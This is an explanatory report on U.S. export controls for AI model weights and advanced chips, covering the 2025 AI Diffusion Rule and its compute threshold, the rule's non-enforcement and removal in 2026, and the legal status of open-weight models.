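# Export Controls on AI Model Weights and U.S. Trade Policy in the Indo-Pacific

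## Export controls, trade agreements and model weights: the basics

Export controls are government rules on what may leave a country and who may receive it. The United States has long applied them to weapons and to goods with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 it began applying them to artificial intelligence, first to the chips that train and run AI models and later, briefly and with little practical effect, to the models themselves. Over the same period it negotiated economic agreements with Indo-Pacific partners, several of which cover the same technology. It remains unsettled whether a trained AI model is a controlled item in the way a chip is, and how far the United States and its allies act together.

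### What model weights are

The systems behind today's chatbots consist mainly of a very long list of numbers, called model weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts its training data well. This takes vast quantities of data and a great deal of computing power, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. Anyone who has the finished weights, the model's architecture (the plan for combining the numbers) and enough computing power can run a copy. Developers of open-weight models let the public download the weights, while developers of closed-weight models keep them private and sell access to the model.

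Each weight usually takes two bytes of storage, so a model with 70 billion weights fills about 140 gigabytes. A model with one trillion weights fills about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can cross an ocean in under five hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Engineers can also round the weights so that each takes a quarter of the space, which shrinks the file by the same proportion with some loss of quality.

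People who use a chat service receive only the model's answers, and the company that runs the service can refuse requests, keep logs, close accounts or withdraw the model. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company, on any sufficiently powerful computers. Further training can strip out the model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy or count how many more exist. The weights are useless without chips to run them on, so controls on weights and controls on chips tend to be discussed together.

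### Four questions for an exporter

Three federal departments share responsibility for U.S. export controls and sanctions, as Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls*. The State Department controls weapons exports, the Treasury administers sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls exports of commercial goods with potential military uses through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives BIS its authority, and the bureau's rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter must answer four questions to determine whether a sale needs a license.

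**Is the item subject to the EAR?** According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover everything in the United States and everything of U.S. origin, wherever it is now. They also cover foreign goods if controlled U.S. content makes up more than a set share of their value, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for destinations such as Cuba and Iran.

Foreign goods with no American parts can also fall under the EAR through the foreign direct product rule, which extends U.S. controls to items made abroad with certain U.S. technology, software or equipment. In June 2026, BIS announced in its *News and Updates* that the German company Bosch would pay a penalty of about $36 million for selling some $72 million worth of sensors and automotive software to the Chinese company Huawei without a license. The products came from Germany, but the plants that made them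 relied on chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers that were themselves direct products of U.S. technology or software, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Besides physical goods, the EAR cover technology and software. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines technology as the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as a chip's blueprint. Software means programs, such as the chip-design tools that the American company Cadence sold to a Chinese military university under an alias, for which BIS fined it $95 million in 2025. Weights fit neither category neatly, since no programmer wrote them as instructions and they do not tell a reader how to build anything. BIS classified them as technology when it added them to its control list. Under the published exclusion, the EAR do not cover technology and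 software that the owner has made freely available to the public. The legal position of open-weight models depends on this exclusion.

The word "export" is also broad. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines it as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, so an engineer in California who uploads a design file to a server in Seoul has exported it. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. BIS treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency, so a Texas company that shows controlled blueprints to an Indian citizen on a work visa has made a deemed export to India. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for university staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways such a release can happen. It is disputed whether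 a foreigner who only uses a model over a network receives an export.

**Does the item have a control list number?** Not every item under the EAR needs a license. The next step is to look for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an ECCN. The first digit gives one of ten categories, and the letter gives one of five groups. In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Items that no entry describes are classified as EAR99.

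ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models. BIS created the entry in January 2025 and announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing it. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the entry, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports, and no entry on the list now names model weights. Newer legal texts use "super intelligence" (SI) where older ones use "artificial intelligence". The U.S. government adopted the term by executive order in 2026, and in these texts it means AI in general.

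An export may need a license because of its destination, its buyer or its use. For each entry on the control list, the regulations specify which destinations require a license. The strictest treatment generally goes to Country Group D:5, the countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China. Foreign companies and institutions on BIS's Entity List trigger a license wherever they are. Some uses also trigger one. BIS (2025) warned in a May policy statement that supplying advanced chips to train an AI model may require a license if the supplier knows the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in a D:5 country.

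BIS can also impose a license requirement on one company, without public rulemaking, by sending it an is-informed letter, a notice that a named export now needs a license. In April 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia disclosed that the government had notified it that exports of the H20, a chip it had designed for China to stay within the existing limits, now needed a license. The letter that BIS sent in June 2026 to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went much further. Its license requirement applied to every foreign person regardless of country or end use, which Mayer Brown (2026) called "without precedent".

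A license exception is a standing permission to export a controlled item without applying for a license, if the exporter meets stated conditions. Since September 2025, for example, exporters have been able to send consumer smartphones and personal computers to Syria under an exception, although other controls on the country remain. If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a license, and BIS decides under a published policy of presumed approval, presumed denial or case-by-case review.

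The sale of an Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip, to a customer in China illustrates the sequence. The EAR apply because the chip's design is American. The chip falls under 3A090, so selling it to China requires a license, and no license exception is available. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny such requests. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips of this class to case-by-case review, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States.

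The EAR apply to the weights of a closed model because they are unpublished and stored on an American server, provided that weights count as technology or software. The weights have no control list number, which would place them in EAR99, a category of items that can go to most customers in most countries without a license. However, they generally cannot go to a company on the Entity List or to a weapons program, because, as Cremean points out, end-user and end-use controls apply even to U.S.-origin items that are not on the control list. BIS can therefore still restrict closed weights after the removal of 4E091, and it can use an is-informed letter to impose a license requirement on a single developer.

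### The chip controls since October 2022

The later disputes all developed around chip rules that BIS began issuing on 7 October 2022. The first rule added advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment to the control list, and it restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip plants. BIS (2023) restated its reasoning a year later, saying that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. BIS gave industry little warning, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China with slower links between chips, which kept them under the limits. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits around total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by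 the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The revised rule also extended the license requirement to more countries, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia, and to companies elsewhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another D:5 country. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added new foreign direct product rules in December 2024, and the rule that briefly controlled weights came a month later.

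### What a trade agreement can do

An export rule binds only the people and goods within the issuing government's reach. BIS can stop a Californian company from selling, and through the foreign direct product rule it can penalize a German one, but it cannot make the German government adopt the same rule, and it cannot lower a foreign tariff. Acting alone can also put U.S. companies at a disadvantage. After the October 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign producers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American sellers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that disadvantage U.S. companies.

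In a trade agreement, each country can commit to something the other could not order it to do, such as adopting matching export controls or letting data flow freely across its border. In return it can get lower tariffs or a promise of market access, meaning the right to sell its goods and services in the other country on stated terms. Export permissions can also be part of the exchange. The United States and the United Arab Emirates signed a framework on AI cooperation in May 2025, and in July 2026 BIS approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips and servers without a license. The Emirates reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in data infrastructure in the United States.

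The strength of such a promise depends partly on its legal form. Under the U.S. Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. It binds the United States under international law and has the same rank as federal statutes in domestic law. An executive agreement is also binding under international law but does not need the two-thirds vote. Congress can approve one by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020. A president can also conclude one alone, as Donald Trump did with Japan on digital trade in 2019. An agreement made this way cannot override a statute, and a later president can generally leave it without asking Congress. A non-binding declaration creates no legal duty, and a government that ignores one risks mainly its reputation. The joint statement that launched the Indo-Pacific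 Economic Framework (IPEF) in May 2022 is an example.

Legal force alone is a poor guide to how much an instrument matters in practice. The January 2025 rule on weights had the full force of U.S. law, but BIS stopped enforcing it four months later with a press release. Allies, by contrast, have coordinated export controls for decades through understandings that are not legally binding. From the early Cold War until March 1994, the United States, Japan, Australia and most of Western Europe did so through a committee called COCOM. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, keeps common control lists that each member implements under its own law. Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so it has been a poor venue for new controls since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States has had to seek agreement elsewhere, often with one partner at a time.

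### The nine cases by date

| Date | Case |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | The United States launches IPEF with thirteen partners; the plans include talks on digital trade. |
| July 2023 and September 2024 | Japan, then the Netherlands, add advanced chipmaking equipment to their own control lists for all regions. |
| January 2025 | BIS puts the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models on the control list as ECCN 4E091. It declines to enforce the rule from May 2025. |
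| January 2025 | The same rule leaves out published weights, so models that anyone can download stay outside the control. |
| July and December 2025 | The White House calls for exports of the whole American AI "stack", from chips to applications. In December the United States and partner governments sign the Pax Silica declaration on technology supply chains. |
| October 2025 | The United States signs trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia that include commitments on export controls. |
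| June 2026 | An is-informed letter to Anthropic cuts off foreign access to two of its models. |
| 19 November 2026 | A BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect and removes ECCN 4E091. |
| By December 2026 | China has drafted controls on exports of its own AI models. |

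## The 2025 rule that put model weights on the control list

BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office. The rule covered the advanced chips used to train AI models and the weights that training produces. Most of the text concerns chips, as did most of the complaints. The shorter part on weights is the only general control on model weights that BIS has written into the EAR.

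### Why BIS chose weights

BIS first described how people could misuse advanced models. American intelligence agencies had judged in early 2024 that AI could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that supplies a beginner with protocols and troubleshooting advice.

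BIS controlled a model's weights rather than its code because the weights are harder to obtain. Developers often document their architectures publicly, and a competitor can reverse-engineer the rest more easily than it can train new weights, which takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. A government that has the architecture but not the weights cannot run the model, and without the chips it cannot train weights of its own. By controlling both chips and weights, the rule made it harder to build an advanced model or to acquire a finished one.

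BIS also noted that Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips. It thought the risk of diversion was greater for weights because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. BIS argued that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could permanently gain all of the model's capabilities without its safeguards.

The rule placed no new restrictions on using American models through apps and programming interfaces, because BIS wanted foreign customers to keep that access. A hospital in India could go on sending questions to an American model, but it could not get a copy of its weights without a license.

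BIS decided which models were advanced enough to control based on compute, the number of mathematical operations used to train them. Research shows that, for a given architecture, more compute generally yields a better model. Developers also decide how much compute to use before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether a model will need a license. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Models below it had already shown what BIS called concerning capabilities, but controlling them would have achieved little because their weights were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

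BIS stated that it knew of no open-weight model above the rule's threshold, but it made no such statement about closed-weight models, which it meant to control.

### How the test for 4E091 worked

The heading of ECCN 4E091 covers the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, but the notes beneath it remove many of those models again. An exporter could work through them in four steps:

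1. Add up the training operations. Below 10²⁶, the entry does not apply.
2. Check whether the weights are published. If they are, they fall outside the entry.
3. If the developer started from someone else's published weights, count the operations it added. The entry does not apply if these come to no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵, or no more than 25 percent of the benchmark figure in step 4, whichever is higher.
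4. Work out how many operations a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. If the model's own training took fewer, the entry does not apply.

The introduction to the rule gives the allowance in step 3 as 2 × 10²⁵, but the amendment itself, the part with legal force, gives it as 2.5 × 10²⁵. *The Parting Blow*, a summary of the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, also uses 2.5 × 10²⁵.

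BIS used a simple network to explain how to count operations. If the network has N weights, running one piece of data through it takes about 2N operations, and working backwards to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations. For a language model, a piece of data is roughly a token, meaning a word or part of a word. A model with one trillion weights, all active at every step, would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The total includes later fine-tuning but not collecting and cleaning the data.

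The count also includes some of the computation used to generate artificial training data. Developers often train a new model partly on text written by an older model, which can pass on much of the older model's ability with relatively little computation. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the older model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations that trained it. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on a new model, and almost a third of the training uses text from its own closed model. The older model took 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 10²⁴ to write the text. The new model then counts as 1.31 × 10²⁶ operations and exceeds the threshold, although neither model reached it alone.

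Three hypothetical models show how the steps fit together. If matching the best published model takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the allowance in step 3 is 25 percent of that, or 3 × 10²⁵, because this is higher than 2.5 × 10²⁵.

| | Heron | Plover | Wren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | New model | Published weights (1.2 × 10²⁶ operations) | New model |
| Operations added by the developer | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
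| Total operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.48 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Weights published? | No | No | No |
| Within the allowance for added training? | Does not apply | Yes | Does not apply |
| Fewer operations than the best published model needs? | No | No | Yes |
| Under 4E091? | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |

Small changes would reverse two of these results. If Plover's developer had added 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have exceeded the allowance and needed a license to export the weights. Wren falls outside the entry only because someone has published a stronger model. It would have been covered in January 2025, when BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10²⁶ operations.

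An exporter did not have to calculate the step 4 figure alone. It could rely on any guidance from BIS or any technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body. It could also ask BIS to classify the model. The notes provided that the figure should not fall as training methods improved. Otherwise a more efficient technique could have lowered it and brought a model under control after its developer had concluded that the model was free to export.

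### Who could receive the weights

The license requirement applied to every destination, including Canada and the United Kingdom. It covered exports from the United States, onward shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers between users in the same foreign country. BIS would presume denial for recipients headquartered outside a short list of partner countries and approval for those headquartered in them. In most cases, recipients from the listed countries would not need to apply, under a new license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA).

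AIA was the only exception available for 4E091. BIS selected the partners by two criteria: their governments had taken measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted to others, and their companies were likely to use advanced models in ways that served shared interests. The list had eighteen names besides the United States:

- in Europe, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom;
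- in the Indo-Pacific, Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan;
- in North America, Canada.

Only four of the thirteen countries that had joined the United States in IPEF were on the rule's list of close allies and partners, which left out India, Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, the Philippines, Brunei and Fiji.

The most important factor was where a company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. Under AIA, the American developer of Heron could send the weights to a Japanese company in Osaka. It could also put them on its own servers in Singapore, because its headquarters were in the United States. It could not use the exception to give them to a Singaporean bank, even if the bank's servers were in the same building, and BIS would presumably have refused a license. No company could use AIA to store weights in China or any other D:5 country. Any facility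 that received the weights had to meet three of the rule's security standards for data centers, but compliance was not due until 15 January 2026.

The rule was more lenient about foreign employees. BIS had classified weights as technology on the control list, even though its introduction to the rule described AI models as software programs. That classification brought weights under the deemed export rule, so without an exemption, each of the many foreign engineers at AI companies might have needed a license to access weights at work. BIS therefore exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a Californian developer could work with Heron's weights, but a visiting researcher employed by a university in Beijing would need a license to see them.

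### Models trained abroad or in the cloud

If the control had covered only American weights, a developer could have easily avoided it by training its model in another country. BIS closed much of this gap with a new foreign direct product rule, which extended the EAR to any model that met the 4E091 test if the computers that trained it contained advanced chips already subject to U.S. controls. The rule treats the weights as a product of those chips. BIS had found that many foreign companies training advanced models, or planning to, used chips made with U.S. technology, and it considered training on that scale impossible without advanced chips.

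A French company that trained a model like Heron in France on Nvidia chips would have had to follow U.S. rules when it exported the weights. It could have sent them to a German customer under License Exception AIA, but it would have needed a U.S. license to send them to an Indian one. The rules would still have applied if the company had trained the model further on other hardware, fine-tuned it, or rounded its weights.

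Cloud companies posed a different problem because they rent out computing power and the customer keeps the models it trains. BIS maintains a list of "red flags", signs that an exporter should ask more questions before going ahead, and the rule added one for cloud companies. If a customer headquartered outside the partner countries wanted help training a 4E091 model, the cloud company was to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the cloud company had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

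BIS was especially concerned about American subsidiaries of foreign companies. Such a subsidiary could train a model on servers in Virginia and receive the weights there without exporting them, but sending them to its parent abroad would be an export. A cloud company that ignored the warning risked being charged with aiding and abetting the violation. The rule allowed the training and only required cloud companies to look into where the weights would go.

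Cloud companies abroad that received chips under AIA faced a stricter condition. Before the first shipment, they had to certify that they would not use the chips to help companies from outside the partner countries train 4E091 models, unless BIS gave permission.

### The country tiers for chips

The chip controls divided countries into three groups. Companies from the partner countries could generally buy advanced chips for use there without a license, after giving certain assurances. Nothing changed for Country Group D:5 and Macau, where BIS already presumed it would deny license applications. All other countries were in a middle group, with limits on how much computing power each could import.

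The rule stated these limits in total processing performance (TPP). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 16,000 TPP per chip. A buyer in the middle group could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. For larger orders, BIS would presume approval until the buyer's country had received about 49,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, and after that it would refuse. Washington could double that ceiling for a government that gave it satisfactory security assurances.

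Data center operators that passed a security review could get more chips, up to a limit per company in each country that rose from about 40,000 in early 2025 to more than 300,000 in 2027. BIS intended the limits to keep these operators' clusters about a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. Operators from the partner countries could apply for a broader approval that covered data centers almost anywhere outside the D:5 countries, but could place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the partner group. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

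### Objections to the rule

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations goes out of date. BIS observed that leading developers were increasing the compute behind their largest models by several multiples each year. If the increase is fourfold, a model that matched the largest in January 2025 would have a sixteenth of the training compute of the largest two years later. It would still need a license unless someone had published the weights of a better model. The threshold also doesn't account for improvements in method. BIS wrote in the same rule that proprietary advances had let closed-weight developers get more capability from the same compute. A company with such advances could train a dangerous model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and export it without a license, while a less efficient competitor would need a license for a weaker one.

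BIS had two answers. The first was that compute is a reasonable proxy rather than an exact measure, and that it would consider better measures as they became available. The second was step 4 of the test, which raises the threshold whenever someone publishes a model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to match. This step releases weaker models from control but never brings in a strong model that took little compute. Still, a developer can count operations before the model exists, which is a major practical advantage over measuring capabilities. China's draft controls on its own AI models use a similar threshold.

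The treatment of open-weight models is harder to defend on the rule's own reasoning. If one stolen copy of Heron is an extreme risk, publishing Heron for everyone to download should be a greater one, yet publication removed the need for a license. This was partly because of the exclusion for published material, but BIS also defended the policy. It judged that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that for the time being their benefits outweighed their risks. Small research groups could study them for safety, and small companies could build products on them, as many of the leading translation apps had done when they started. BIS promised to keep watching the risks.

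That defense depended on open-weight models staying behind, and so did the control itself. The notes to 4E091 do not require the best published model to be American. If a Chinese developer published weights that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match, Heron would drop off the U.S. control list. This makes some sense, because there is little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But it also meant that foreign companies could narrow the U.S. control by publishing their own model weights.

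The loudest complaints were about how the rule ranked countries. More than 100 countries in the middle group faced limits on chips, and many objected, as did the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The chipmakers argued that some of these countries would turn to China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not necessarily rely on the United States for AI. The European Commission complained that the rule had reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the partner list, so the rule also treated countries within the EU's single market differently.

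BIS had tried to soften the ranking. A country could earn a higher ceiling through government assurances, and a company could earn one by passing the security review, so the middle group was not meant to be permanent. But when BIS published the rule, its list of countries that had given such assurances was empty. BIS had ranked countries before negotiating with most of them, and it lost the chance to find out whether they would have accepted the offer. The complaints in the ABC News report concern chips, not weights. BIS dropped 4E091, the control on weights, along with the chip tiers because both were in the same rule.

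### From non-enforcement to removal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before its formal publication, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, had told staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Press coverage treated the rule as repealed, but the text of the EAR did not change for another eighteen months.

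| Period | Status of ECCN 4E091 | Position of a company exporting the weights it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 January 2025 | Did not exist | No entry on the control list named weights |
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | On the list and in effect | Compliance not yet due; from 13 May, BIS had also said that it would not enforce the rule |
| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | On the list and legally in effect | License required unless AIA applied, but BIS did not enforce the requirement |
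| From 19 November 2026 | Removed | No license required under 4E091; controls on particular users and uses remain, and BIS can still send an is-informed letter |

Part of the confusion arose because the web version of the announcement said the department had "announced" the rescission of the rule, while the PDF version said it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, so that Congress can reject them.

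The Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the Diffusion Rule, which would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rescission was complete. It argued that the announcement was a preliminary step and merely told the public how BIS would use its discretion over enforcement. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), issued on 12 May, found that the rescission was unfinished and therefore not yet open to review. But it also found that the decision to stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule was final, applied to every company, and suspended license requirements that were still law. That decision was therefore itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

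GAO compared the announcement with an earlier Education Department decision to be lenient for twelve months with borrowers who missed student loan payments. Those borrowers still owed the money, and interest kept accruing, so GAO had not required the department to submit that policy to Congress. The Commerce Department, by contrast, had acted as though the duties in the Diffusion Rule no longer existed. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the rule remained legally in effect and that no valid action had excused companies from complying. A developer that sent covered weights to an Indian customer in the summer of 2026 would have broken the law, although BIS had said publicly that it would not enforce the rule. When BIS restricted two Anthropic models that June, it used an is-informed letter rather than the entry for weights still on its control list.

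The non-enforcement policy also left exporters unsure which older chip controls still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the sections that contained them. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 license requirement for chips going to foreign subsidiaries of companies from D:5 countries and Macau remained in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

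Kessler promised a replacement in May 2025. The department sent a draft to other agencies for review in late February 2026, then withdrew it in March without explanation. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which cites Reuters, the draft would have tied license conditions to the size of a chip order and required buyers building the largest clusters to invest in American AI infrastructure.

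BIS finally repealed the Diffusion Rule in a rule about renting advanced chips in foreign data centers. It released the text on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on publication three days later, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS acknowledged in the text that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The November rule restored license requirements for chips going to five countries from the old middle group (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) but created no new control list entry for model weights.

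## Model weights that anyone can download

On 1 December 2026, Amazon posted the weights of its new model, Ergo, on Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, and the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes (Cornelißen, 2026, *Amazon Ergo*). Anyone, including people in China, can download it for free. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo ranked first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it published. The company needed no export license because published material falls outside the EAR.

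### What counts as published

The exclusion is in section 734.7 of the EAR, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.7*. Unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". That can happen through a library, a subscription that anyone can buy, unlimited distribution at an open conference, or a post on a public website. Amazon's upload was a post on a public website.

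The exclusion has no threshold for computing power or capability, so it would cover the published weights of even the most capable model in the world. ECCN 4E091 had also exempted published weights, so its removal in November changed nothing for Amazon.

Publishing a model's weights changes how export controls apply to them. Huawei is on the Entity List, so on 30 November Amazon would have needed a license to send it Ergo's weights, assuming that weights count as technology or software. A day later, Huawei could download the same file from a public website.

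This treatment applies only to what the owner has published. Amazon has not released Ergo's training data or code, as International Business Times Australia's *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026) points out. An Amazon engineer who sends the training code to a colleague abroad is still exporting it, although that would rarely require a license. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that AI openness is never all or nothing and that the law should treat each component separately, which Section 734.7 already does.

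### Restrictive licenses, gated downloads and staged releases

Ergo's license is a private contract between Amazon and anyone who downloads the model. It allows commercial use, fine-tuning, redistribution and sale, but every copy must include the license and every user must follow Amazon's acceptable use rules. A company that hosts the model for others needs a separate contract if its corporate group has revenue above $20 million a year.

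ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) describes the revenue condition as a limit on resale. Cornelißen reads it more narrowly, as applying only to companies that let outsiders run the model on their servers. On that reading, everyone remains free to pass on copies, which is what the exclusion concerns. The acceptable-use rules govern only what people do with the model once they have it. Many ordinary open-source licenses also require each copy to carry the license, and companies routinely treat that software as published. Ergo therefore very probably qualifies for the exclusion.

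A license that limits who may receive the weights could keep them from counting as published. Microsoft told the Commerce Department in 2024 that a model "must be freely and publicly available without limitation on distribution" to qualify, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models*. Weights that researchers may use but not share would fail that test, and on a plain reading, weights whose license bars people in certain countries would too. A developer that used its license to keep a model out of China could therefore bring the weights back under the EAR.

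Developers often use a vaguer clause. NVIDIA's open-model agreement (2026), for example, requires users to comply with U.S. export and sanctions law, including its limits on destinations and end users. Such a clause mostly repeats duties that users already have. The EAR impose no duties on published weights, so the clause should not change the weights' status as published, although Americans must still obey sanctions.

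Some developers require users to give a name and email address and accept terms before downloading model weights. Section 734.7 covers subscriptions open to any individual who wants one, so weights behind a form that accepts everyone should still count as published. If the developer reviews each request and turns some people away, the weights are not published. In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. It is unclear whether a leak of that kind counts as publication, since the public has the file but the owner never lifted the restriction.

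In a staged release, the developer sells access first and posts the weights later. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to the National Law Review. If an American company did the same, its weights would stay under the EAR until it posted them. It could probably share them early with some foreigners, because section 734.7 also covers material sent to reviewers, conference organizers or researchers doing fundamental research, if the sender intends to publish it. The section would not cover sending the weights to a cloud company in Frankfurt that wanted to prepare its servers for launch day, but with 4E091 gone, that would normally need no license.

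### Stopping a release before it happens

BIS has its best chance to act before a developer uploads the weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department gave two legal grounds in its June letter to Anthropic. One is a provision of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is the section of the EAR that authorizes is-informed letters. BIS could use the same grounds in a letter to a developer that has announced an open release.

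The developer might reply that posting the weights would take them out of the regulations. BIS might answer that posting them for the world to download is itself an export of weights that are still controlled. Section 734.7 does not settle which is right, and few companies would risk criminal penalties to test the question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the section's exclusion a "plausible out" for Anthropic, but it fits Anthropic poorly because the company had sold access to its models and kept the weights private. A developer that had already posted its weights would have a much better claim.

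The government could also rewrite the exclusion. BIS wrote section 734.7 and can amend it, and ECRA lets the bureau do so without the usual public comment period. The section already has two exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under the EAR unless its source code is public and meets certain criteria, which for non-standard cryptography include notifying BIS and the National Security Agency by email. Files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a firearm also stay under the EAR, even after someone has posted them online. The firearm exception is the closer precedent for weights, because it covers files that a machine uses directly and that few people would read.

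A rule for weights modeled on the encryption exception would only require developers to send a notice, while one modeled on the rule for gun files could require a license. Either would apply mainly to American developers, since BIS cannot stop a company in Beijing from posting its own weights. The White House has also shown little interest in such controls. In August 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

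Congress has barred the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most U.S. sanctions, to restrict "informational materials". The EAR, which BIS administers, have no such limit, according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review. If BIS tried to require a license to publish weights, the main obstacle would be the First Amendment's protection of speech.

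### Are weights speech?

The relevant cases come from the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department refused him permission, and he sued.

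Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts the rulings that followed. The trial court held that both the paper and the source code were speech, and that requiring government permission to publish them was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It suggested that even object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, was protected. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but on narrower grounds. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and it expressly did not rule on object code.

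The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but never ruled. According to Rozenshtein, the government settled and let Bernstein post his work. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other judges have borrowed its reasoning.

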